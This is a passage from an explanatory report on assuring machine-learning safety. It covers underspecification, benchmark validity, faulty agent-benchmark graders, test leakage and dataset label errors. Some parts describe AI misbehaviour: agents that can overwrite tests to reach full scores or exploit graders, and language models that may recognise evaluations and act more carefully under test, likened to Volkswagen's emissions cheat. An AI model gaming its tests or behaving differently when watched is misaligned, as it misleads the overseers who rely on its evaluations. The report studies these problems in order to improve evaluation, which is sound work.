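2. The held-out data come from the same source, so these settings also get about the same test score.
3. Nothing in the procedure favours the settings that would work in new conditions. Arbitrary details decide which one the developer gets, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training.
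4. In conditions that the data didn't cover, the settings give different answers.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The drop in average accuracy is ordinary distribution shift, which affects every copy. The evidence of underspecification is that the standard deviation grew more than 20-fold, and a copy's ordinary score barely helped predict its score on the pixelated images. A larger model with far more training data had the same problem with low-contrast images. The effect depends on how the images are altered, and when they were too bright, the ResNet-50 copies differed by only 0.3 points.

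The same pattern appeared in models meant for real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker, because chance could explain the variation in three of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues checked. Copies of a language model were about equally good at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs.

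This is in some ways worse for assurance than the ImageNet result. It means that a held-out score can't distinguish a model that will work with a new camera from one that won't. It also undermines the argument that a retrained model is safe because the same procedure produced a safe one last year. Engineers using an underspecified procedure have to repeat the relevant tests on every version they release.

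D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could require good behaviour in the new conditions without giving up accuracy, because if many models share the best score, some of them may also behave well in those conditions.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Unlike tests of pedestrian detectors, benchmarks for language models often aim to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests, and they use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. They look for two signs in particular, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models. Different tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with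 each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. These figures are based on reviewers' judgments about papers, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

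One of their examples shows how a benchmark with no errors can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. The AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A language model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how well the model will do with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

The safety case here is weakest where it connects the evidence to the wording of the claim. If a developer cites a harmlessness benchmark to support the claim that a model is harmless, the case also needs an argument that the benchmark's definition of harm matches the harms in the hazard list. Without that argument, a perfect score supports only the claim that the model does well on that benchmark.

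### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task. Grading them is harder than grading a multiple-choice exam. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity). Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. The table shows four of the ten and CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues examined separately.

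| Benchmark | What the agent does | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handles customers' requests | Some requests are impossible, and the grader accepts doing nothing as the right response | An agent that always does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Adds features to software | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
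| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operates a web browser | Websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks web applications | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes simple exploits that brought scores close to perfect on nine of ten agent benchmarks.

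The claim determines whether a score that is too high or too low is dangerous. An inflated score is dangerous if the claim is that an agent can do a job reliably. If the claim is that a model can't break into websites, the danger is a score that is too low, and a broken task like those in OSWorld would look like reassuring evidence.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which an AI agent checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for such faults. The agent flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was highest, at 42.2%, in benchmarks for safety and alignment, where graders are often language models. These figures are probably too high. When Wang and colleagues compared a similar audit with three lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings clearly matched a listed fault, though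 some of the others were also real because the lists were incomplete. Even if half the flags were wrong, about one task in eight would have a major problem.

OpenAI's experience with coding benchmarks suggests that careful human review doesn't prevent this. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in public software, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests or descriptions. One test accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

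It later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of 100 random tasks, found leniency to be the most common fault, but OpenAI's human reviewers considered it the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks.

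A program can pass a sound automatic test and still fail validation in the engineers' sense, which is a check that it meets users' needs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) Four people who maintain software used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR scaled the results to allow for the reviewers' strictness. The models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic grader. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the work, and the newest model in the study dates from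 2025.

### Leaked tests and recognised tests

A held-out test set is useful only if the developers kept it out of the training data. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. Researchers have deliberately added test questions to training data and trained models from scratch to measure the effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites several such experiments as clear evidence that models memorise the leaked material and use it.

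*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test for leaks in four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it continue past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same test set, with their answers, in the original order. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original.

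The researchers then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks and gave no credit for leaked items. Two models lost less than 2 points, a third lost 5, and ERNIE lost 16.6, falling from first place to last. The adjusted scores are pessimistic, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the ranking changed, which it had not done in Recht and colleagues' work. Leaks differ between developers, so removing credit for them doesn't lower every score by a similar amount, as using harder photographs does.

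Agents can also do worse when familiar tasks are changed. MaxxBench, a benchmark that Lo and Lo published in 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for two agents on both versions. One agent's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and the other's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may also have been somewhat harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. In either case, the test result is not a sample of what the model does with new problems.

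A model can also behave differently in a test than in use, even if it has not encountered the test before. Test tasks often look artificial, and language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its results may not carry over to use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. A language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anybody intending it.

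When a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in testing may not carry over to use, and a larger test doesn't solve this. If the model recognises a thousand trials as tests and fails none of them, the results bound its failure rate only for trials it recognises. Experimenters can vary how much a task looks like a test and compare the results, but finding no difference rules out an effect only from the cues they varied.

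### How well the remedies work

D'Amour and colleagues recommend three kinds of stress test. Testers can report accuracy separately for each subgroup, alter a whole test set (for instance by adding simulated snow), or change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. These tests revealed differences that the ordinary score had hidden. However, copies of the ImageNet model that did well on one kind of corruption were not reliably better on another, so passing a snow test is little evidence that a model can handle blur. Every scenario in the hazard analysis needs its own test, and the samples soon become small. The skin-condition data had only 109 images for one skin type, and a perfect result on those would still allow an error rate of nearly 3%.

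Fresh test sets are good at exposing inflated scores, as the rebuilt ImageNet and the altered coding tasks both show, but they don't stay fresh. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, after which the benchmarks are hard to keep out of training data. Newer tests can also be faulty, as SWE-bench Pro shows. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, and admits that this takes a lot of resources. Private tests are also a problem for assurance because outsiders can't check them for the faults they keep finding in public ones.

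Repairing the tests has had the clearest measured success. Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into a checklist, and applying it to CVE-Bench removed 33 points of overestimated performance. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. But this was only one benchmark, and the people who applied the checklist had also written it. Wang and colleagues' audit suggests that AI can make it practical to run such checks on every benchmark, if people review what it flags. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, another agent benchmark, by nearly 10% and changed the ranking of models.

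Reporting uncertainty is easy but helps less than one might hope. The best model's 95% confidence interval on the original ImageNet test was 82.5% to 83.2%, but the model scored 72.2% on the rebuilt test. The interval correctly described sampling error and no other source of error. A reader who took it as the likely range of performance in use would have been more misled than one who saw only the score and treated it as approximate.

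### The frequency that experiments leave out

These experiments all show what happens under a condition the experimenter chose, but not how often that condition will occur in a given deployment, which the risk calculation also requires. D'Amour and colleagues pixelated every image in their test. If one image in a thousand were that bad in use, the average accuracy of their ResNet-50 copies would fall from 75.9% to 75.8%. If one in five were, it would fall to 64.7%.

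The frequency of errors can also change when the model and the hospital's equipment stay the same. The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning tends to reduce errors on common cases even when that increases errors on rare ones. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital will therefore make more mistakes at a hospital for military veterans if conditions that were rare among the university hospital's patients are common among the veterans.

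These frequencies have to come from the place of use. A hospital can count its patients before it installs a model, and a car maker can consult weather records. The developer of a general-purpose language model can count what people did with the previous model, but people will use a more capable one in ways that the earlier records don't contain.

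## What published research measures and values

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual peer-reviewed conferences, and the accepted papers are a reasonable guide to what the field rewards. If the National Academies committee is right that machine learning and safety engineering barely interact, the papers should show it. Several teams have read or counted enough of them to check.

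### What influential papers emphasise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property its authors treated as desirable. Performance came up in 96 of the papers, typically as a better score than earlier methods on some dataset. Generalization, meaning good performance across a range of data or tasks, came up in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77.

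The team also graded how the authors justified their projects. In 68 papers the authors mentioned no need outside the research field, and in just 4 they explained rigorously how the work would serve such a need. In 98 they did not mention possible negative effects, even though some of these papers were about face-swapping or identifying people in images.

Birhane and colleagues found that the machine learning papers they studied consistently defined performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, with equal weight for each, and never discussed an alternative. This might trouble a safety engineer, because such an average can hide a detector's failures on wet nights.

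These percentages cover only influential papers, which the team chose deliberately. Researchers mostly cite general methods that they can reuse, so even a very good study of one braking system's hazards would probably not have been included. The team also skipped the experiments sections, which may report robustness tests not mentioned elsewhere. Some of the papers are on topics such as faster optimisation, where it is hard to say what negative effect they should have mentioned. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a paper expressed but agreed well about negative effects, so the 98% is more reliable than the exact ranking of values.

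Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, looked beyond famous papers by using software to label the research values in 226,600 abstracts from 86 conferences and journals between 2013 and 2022. Abstracts in computer vision emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty, so these priorities are not limited to highly cited work.

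Their list of ten values includes societal implications and a combined category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, but not safety. This omission is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because three of the researchers drew up the list from a sample of only 100 abstracts. Safety was presumably too rare in that sample to get its own category, so the software could not detect it in the rest.

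### How researchers test their models

Authors may not measure the qualities they praise in an introduction. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined the measurements in 200 papers: 100 on language from the ACL conference (2017–2021), 75 on computer vision from CVPR (2019–2021) and 25 on medical imaging from MICCAI (2021). In 195 of them, the authors evaluated a model. The table shows how many papers included each kind of test or analysis, and a paper can count in several rows.

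| | Language (97 papers) | Computer vision (73) | Medical imaging (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on data distributed like the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Test on data distributed differently | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Statistical significance of differences | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars, or variation between runs | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

The remaining 142 papers, or 73%, reported no test on differently distributed data. Without such a test, researchers could not notice the kinds of failure that Recht, D'Amour and their colleagues found. Medical imaging papers reported error bars most often (40%) and tests on such data least often (16%), although hospitals differ in equipment and patients. This pattern could be due to chance, because it comes from only 25 papers from one year.

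Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 76 papers. Another 74 used the F-score or a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct regions of an image. For a pedestrian detector, the F-score combines the share of pedestrians it finds with the share of its detections that are real. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that accuracy and the usual F-score both stay the same if the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. A developer of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, could not use either measure to check whether the system meets its requirements, which set separate limits for missed pedestrians and false alarms because the two lead to different hazards.

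The researchers divided the papers among themselves, so most papers presumably had a single reader, but misreadings are unlikely to explain a split as uneven as 175 to 53. The sample also ends in 2021, before general-purpose language models came to dominate the field, so the field's habits may have changed by 2026.

### Testing a method and testing an application

Hutchinson and colleagues explain these habits without blaming carelessness, by distinguishing two reasons for evaluating a model. In a learner-centric evaluation, researchers test a trained model to judge the method that produced it. In an application-centric evaluation, they test it to predict what will happen when somebody uses it among particular people and machines.

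To find out which of two training methods produces better pedestrian detectors, researchers should train both detectors on the same photographs, test them on the same held-out photographs and keep everything else constant. They want a result that applies to many uses, so they should leave out the details of any particular car, and an average is a sensible summary. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, the models' scores fell but their ranking hardly changed, which is evidence that this kind of comparison works.

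A car maker has one detector and one car, and needs to know about almost everything that the researchers rightly left out. Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that would let the car maker treat the researchers' accuracy figure as an answer anyway. Applied to the detector, they are:

1. Consequentialism: only the direct results of using the detector matter, so nobody needs to ask how its developers collected the data or whether they followed the rules.
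2. Abstractability from context: the detector's surroundings reduce to its inputs and the correct answers. The brakes and the driver drop out.
3. Input myopia: once the detector has given its answer, nobody looks at the picture again. Missing someone on the pavement counts the same as missing someone crossing the road.
4. Quantifiability: a single number can express how good or bad each outcome is, and it makes sense to average these numbers over everyone affected.
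5. Equivalent failures: all wrong answers are equally bad, so ghost braking is no better or worse than a missed pedestrian.
6. Test data validity: accuracy on the test set is a good estimate of accuracy on the road.

Safety engineers would accept some of these values. They too put numbers on harm, by combining its probability with its severity, so they accept a version of quantifiability. They also care mainly about consequences, although they sometimes judge software by how its developers worked, as in the aviation guideline DO-178C.

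The remaining assumptions are needed to turn an accuracy figure into an estimate of risk. Each term in the engineers' sum over scenarios includes the probability that a miss leads to harm as a factor. If context, inputs and types of failure make no difference, that probability is the same number h in every scenario, and the sum simplifies to risk = h × P(miss). If the test data are also valid, the miss rate on the test set can be used for P(miss), and a detector with a better score is safer. In the earlier example, a miss on a wet night was 50 times as likely to cause harm as a miss by day, so treating h as a constant would have been badly wrong.

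On this account, researchers build tests that suit their own question, and problems arise when other people use the results to answer a different one. That is probably largely true, but some research also falls short on its own question. Researchers who compare methods need to know whether a difference is real, yet only 26 of the 195 papers had error bars. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper calling for the publication of negative results, cites an analysis of machine learning competitions in which several winners' margins were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

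Some researchers also claim to be working on an application. Karl and colleagues describe a review of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising and found no model of any clinical use. Because these models were meant for medical use, their developers can hardly defend them as only a comparison of training methods.

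Karl and colleagues blame incentives. Conferences ask reviewers to judge a paper's significance and novelty, which are hard to assess, so reviewers fall back on whether the new method beats the old ones. If so, even a researcher who cares about safety has little reason to spend months on a hazard analysis, since it won't raise the score. Karl and colleagues argue this without measuring how reviewers decide, and they admit to having had papers rejected for uncompetitive results. But their argument fits the learner-centric explanation, because researchers who want to compare methods will favor the one that performs best.

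### A gap that was smaller than expected

A team at McMaster University in Canada set out to measure the neglect directly. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems much faster than they were checking whether the results were safe. They searched 16 conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 for titles containing words such as "safety" or "assurance" together with a machine learning term, added some papers they already knew of, and ended up with 140. They sorted these by topic:

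| Where the papers appeared | Using machine learning in safety-critical systems | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | Using machine learning to analyse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |
| Reported total | 38 | 36 | 74 |

(Some papers fit two topics, and the rows add up to slightly more than the reported totals.)

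The 38 and the 36 are close, although a gap was expected between them. Askarpour and colleagues called this good news but "too good to be true". They reasoned that people who build a learned component for a car may not mention safety in their papers' titles, so a search for safety words would miss those papers. To check, they searched two vehicle conferences using only the machine learning terms. They found no papers on the safety of systems containing machine learning in six years of the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and a couple at the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems.

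The second search is a fair test of the team's suspicion, but it covers only one industry, and researchers with a safety paper about cars may prefer to send it to a safety conference. The results of the first search should also count. Interest in the safety of learned systems rose in 2020, and the team concluded that its original hypothesis would have been true only before then. The team also remarked that the machine learning community tends to ignore safety, but in its own table, machine learning venues published more papers on the safety of learned systems than safety venues did. The safety researchers mostly used machine learning as a tool, for example to analyse accident records.

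The numbers of papers are equal, but both may be inadequate. The 19 papers came from six machine learning venues over six years, and three of those venues accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 alone, according to figures in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026).

### Safety research under other names

Machine learning researchers could reasonably object that they do a great deal of safety work under other names. A search for "safety" in titles misses most of their work on robustness (whether a model still works when its inputs change), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and red-teaming (attacking a model to provoke harmful behaviour).

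Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Silva defines safety research narrowly, as work on the misuse, misalignment and loss of control of highly capable systems, and puts the robustness of ordinary vision models in a separate class.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, uses a looser definition and reports that safety papers made up about 12% of the total at leading conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. On Silva's definition, the share was still only 1.5% in 2023. Safety research has therefore grown either very rapidly or steadily, depending on the definition used, but in either case it is no longer true that the field pays safety little attention.

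This work does not necessarily amount to assurance. In Silva's data, interpretability, red-teaming and training methods for alignment (making models behave as intended) account for 72% of safety papers. Researchers relied on automated metrics in 93.8% of the papers, drew on deployed systems in 0.8% and audited a system in 0.4%, or about nine of 2,182. They named no harm in 37% of the abstracts, whereas a safety engineer starts by identifying the harm. Silva's main purpose is to show that AI safety research neglects harm to Black communities, and coding abstracts will miss things that appear only later in a paper. Still, the pattern would hold even if a good many papers were misclassified.

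Each kind of research could still contribute to an assurance case:

- Robustness tests give a better estimate of how a detector performs in rain or at night. Hutchinson and colleagues note that some of these tests drop the assumption of test data validity and keep the other five, so the result is still an average in which all errors are equal.
- A successful red-team attack can refute a claim that a model never does something. Failed attacks are harder to use. Attackers look for weak points instead of sampling from normal use, so 10,000 failures don't give a 3/n bound on how often the model will go wrong in service.
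- Interpretability might eventually matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby distrust tests of neural networks because engineers can't understand the design, and that is what interpretability researchers hope to change.
- Alignment training changes the model, so engineers would need to measure the result as they would after redesigning a brake.

Most of this work therefore provides "evidence without the argument". It does not specify a particular use or a tolerable risk, or give a reason to think that the evidence is sufficient. Not every research paper should have to do this, just as nobody expects a metallurgist who measures the fatigue of steel to write the safety case for a bridge. But the bridge engineer needs to know under what conditions the metallurgist tested the steel and how much the results varied. In Hutchinson and colleagues' sample, 73% of the papers had no test under different conditions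 and 87% had no error bars, so they would often provide poor evidence even for someone willing to supply the argument.

### What impact statements changed

Conferences have tried to make authors think about the consequences of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Only 10% of authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable", which the rules allowed. Even for theory papers, 75% of authors made some attempt at a statement.

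This is a striking change for a single year compared with the 98% of influential papers that didn't mention negative effects, but the comparison is loose because an author could comply by describing only benefits. The average statement was 169 words long, with 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues found some thoughtful statements, and they note that authors had little guidance and few examples to follow. They add that authors have an incentive to play down harms, since the reviewers who read the statements also decide whether to accept the paper.

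In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a question about negative impacts in a longer checklist. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) reports that ICML, CVPR and ACL introduced similar requirements. According to the NeurIPS guidelines reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the conference expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", but authors should still point out any direct path to a harmful use. Expecting many papers to have no particular application reflects the learner-centric view and gives most authors an easy reason not to discuss negative impacts.

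*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines 3,124 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. Authors complied more with questions on reproducibility than with those on ethics and societal impact, and most dismissed the risks of their work. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the NeurIPS checklist for leading researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy.

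The larger problem for assurance is that the conferences have never required authors to say which system would cause harm, how often, how severe the harm would be or what would prevent it. A safety engineer would want to know all of this, but an author can fully meet the requirement by writing that better image generators might help people make deepfakes. However, the 2020 experiment suggests that authors will write something new if acceptance depends on it.

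### What papers cannot show about industry

Companies build most of the systems that need assurance, and they also shape the published research. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008–2009 to 79% in 2018–2019. But companies choose what to publish, so their papers are not representative of their work.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk areas of use such as medicine,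 finance and misinformation.

These percentages are probably too low. Strauss and colleagues identified the areas by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical keywords were terms like "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper on reading X-rays might not count. They also left out system cards, the reports in which developers describe the tests and safeguards of a released model. Silva's count likewise excludes industry reports. Both teams omitted the documents in which a company would be most likely to discuss the safety of its product.

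The published record may also be getting less informative. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies and universities published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons, so a fall in published safety papers could mean either less safety work or the same amount with less of it published.

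Companies have user logs, incident reports and internal test results that outside researchers rarely see, and they have legal and commercial reasons to keep this material private. Car makers may have detailed hazard analyses that they would never submit to a conference. The absence of safety papers at the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium therefore does not indicate how much of this analysis exists inside the companies, if any.

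## Audits of datasets and model documentation

Companies keep much of their safety analysis private, but developers publish many datasets and model documents, which outsiders can audit. Datasets matter more for a learned component than for ordinary software because its labelled examples serve as a specification, so a wrong label is in effect a wrong requirement.

### What assurance asks of a dataset

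The four properties that Ashmore and colleagues want in a dataset each have a specific meaning:

- Relevance: the data reflect the behaviour that developers want in the intended operational domain. Photographs taken from cars may not be enough for a tram. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) points out that existing datasets only partly cover the urban conditions in which trams and heavy trucks operate.
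- Completeness: the data include suitable combinations of features from across that domain. If every pedestrian photographed after dark is standing under a street lamp, the dataset has pedestrians at night but none in the dark.
- Balance: no class or feature crowds out the others. Data from volunteers, for example, may come almost entirely from people between 20 and 40.
- Accuracy: the sensor readings and labels match what was in front of the camera.

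The test data must also be independent of the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists independence among the properties it takes from ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification for AI safety. Leaks can be subtle. Ashmore and colleagues describe medical data in which identifiers had distinctive values for patients who already had a diagnosis, so a model could learn to use the identifier instead of the scan.

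*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that test data contain each operating condition in the proportion expected in use, which is right for estimating an overall failure rate. But such a dataset has very few examples of rare conditions, some of which are dangerous. Engineers can collect extra examples of rare conditions and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use, if they know those frequencies.

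Safety engineers would derive the requirements for a dataset from the hazards. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises a two-way link between each safety requirement and the dataset requirements that support it. If an auditor finds too few night photographs, the engineers can look up which safety requirement the dataset fails to support.

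The National Academies committee observes that the dominant machine learning methodology assumes somebody has already collected the data, and it lists better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap. AMLAS, the York method, does have a separate stage for data. Ashmore and colleagues found few methods for establishing data accuracy, and suggest that researchers may neglect the problem because they often reuse existing datasets such as ImageNet.

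### How many combinations a street has

Completeness is the hardest of the four properties to achieve because the number of combinations to cover multiplies with each condition added. If engineers describe the pedestrian detector's operational domain with five lighting levels, six types of weather, eight types of road and ten pedestrian postures, there are 5 × 6 × 8 × 10, or 2,400, combinations. Adding five speeds for the car raises this to 12,000, which still leaves out clothing, distance and parked vehicles that block the view.

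Confirming SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians separately in each of the 2,400 combinations would require it to detect 42 out of 42 pedestrians in each one, or 100,800 in total. Random driving would not supply them. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a dataset that follows the mix of conditions in real driving, with 9% recorded at night, 5% on snow or ice, and 4% on rural roads. If these conditions occurred independently, 10,000 random pictures would include about two from a snowy rural road at night, and those two might not show any pedestrians.

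The usual compromise is to cover pairs of conditions. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) calls full coverage infeasible for realistic domains and proposes measuring how many pairs a dataset includes, such as rain with tarmac or night with crouching. The four features above have 308 pairs. Each picture covers six of them, but only one of the 80 pairs of road and posture, so a complete set needs at least 80 pictures. Confirming the 7% limit for every pair would take at least 80 × 42, or 3,360 pedestrians, which is manageable.

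Borg and colleagues did something similar for SMIRK. Their pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 possible combinations of features such as appearance, walking speed and crossing angle, and they chose 25 that together included every pair of feature values. They used a simulator, so they could create any scenario they liked.

Covering every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that requires three at once. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) gives some idea of how much combinations matter. The experiment added varying amounts of fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground to 7,481 street photographs from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Three detectors had to keep an F-score of at least 0.65. The score fell below this requirement somewhere in the range in 5 of 15 cases when one condition varied, 19 of 27 when two varied, and 19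 of 21 when three varied.

Part of that increase was inevitable, because the settings for fog and rain together include those with fog alone. The weather was also artificial. Even so, a developer who tested each condition separately would have formed a much more favorable view of these detectors than one who tested pairs.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Auditors can measure accuracy more directly than completeness, by checking the labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They used software to flag examples where a trained model's prediction strongly contradicted the label, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

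About half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because the workers did not check examples that the software had not flagged.

The rates are much higher in some newer benchmarks. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two tests in which a model turns an English question into a database query. An AI agent looked for errors, and human experts made the final decisions. The table gives four results from Northcutt and colleagues, followed by both of Jin and Zhu's.

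| Test set | Task | Examples with errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small photographs | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Classify sketches | 10.1% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Turn questions into database queries | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Turn questions into complex database queries | 62.8% |

The last two figures are not quite comparable with the others, since Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions as errors. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found errors in only 32% of its examples. But many of the errors are plain mistakes. One official answer includes kindergarten when the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, and another swaps latitude and longitude.

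Not all of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the check were clearly wrong. Workers agreed on the software's alternative in 1,428 cases, but in another 597 they thought both labels were right, as when a photograph shows two objects. Still, at least 5.8% of the labels are doubtful, which is more than the 5% error rate of an excellent model. Such a model's score therefore depends heavily on how it handles pictures whose correct answer is in dispute.

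### What wrong labels do to rankings

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 left the ranking of models unchanged. That is reassuring for researchers who use these test sets to compare methods.

Wrong labels in a test set can change which of two models ranks higher. On mislabelled examples, larger models tended to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes, so they did worse than smaller models on those examples once the labels were corrected. If the share of such examples in ImageNet rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Developers whose data is messier than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model and not find out, because they would score both models against the same wrong labels.

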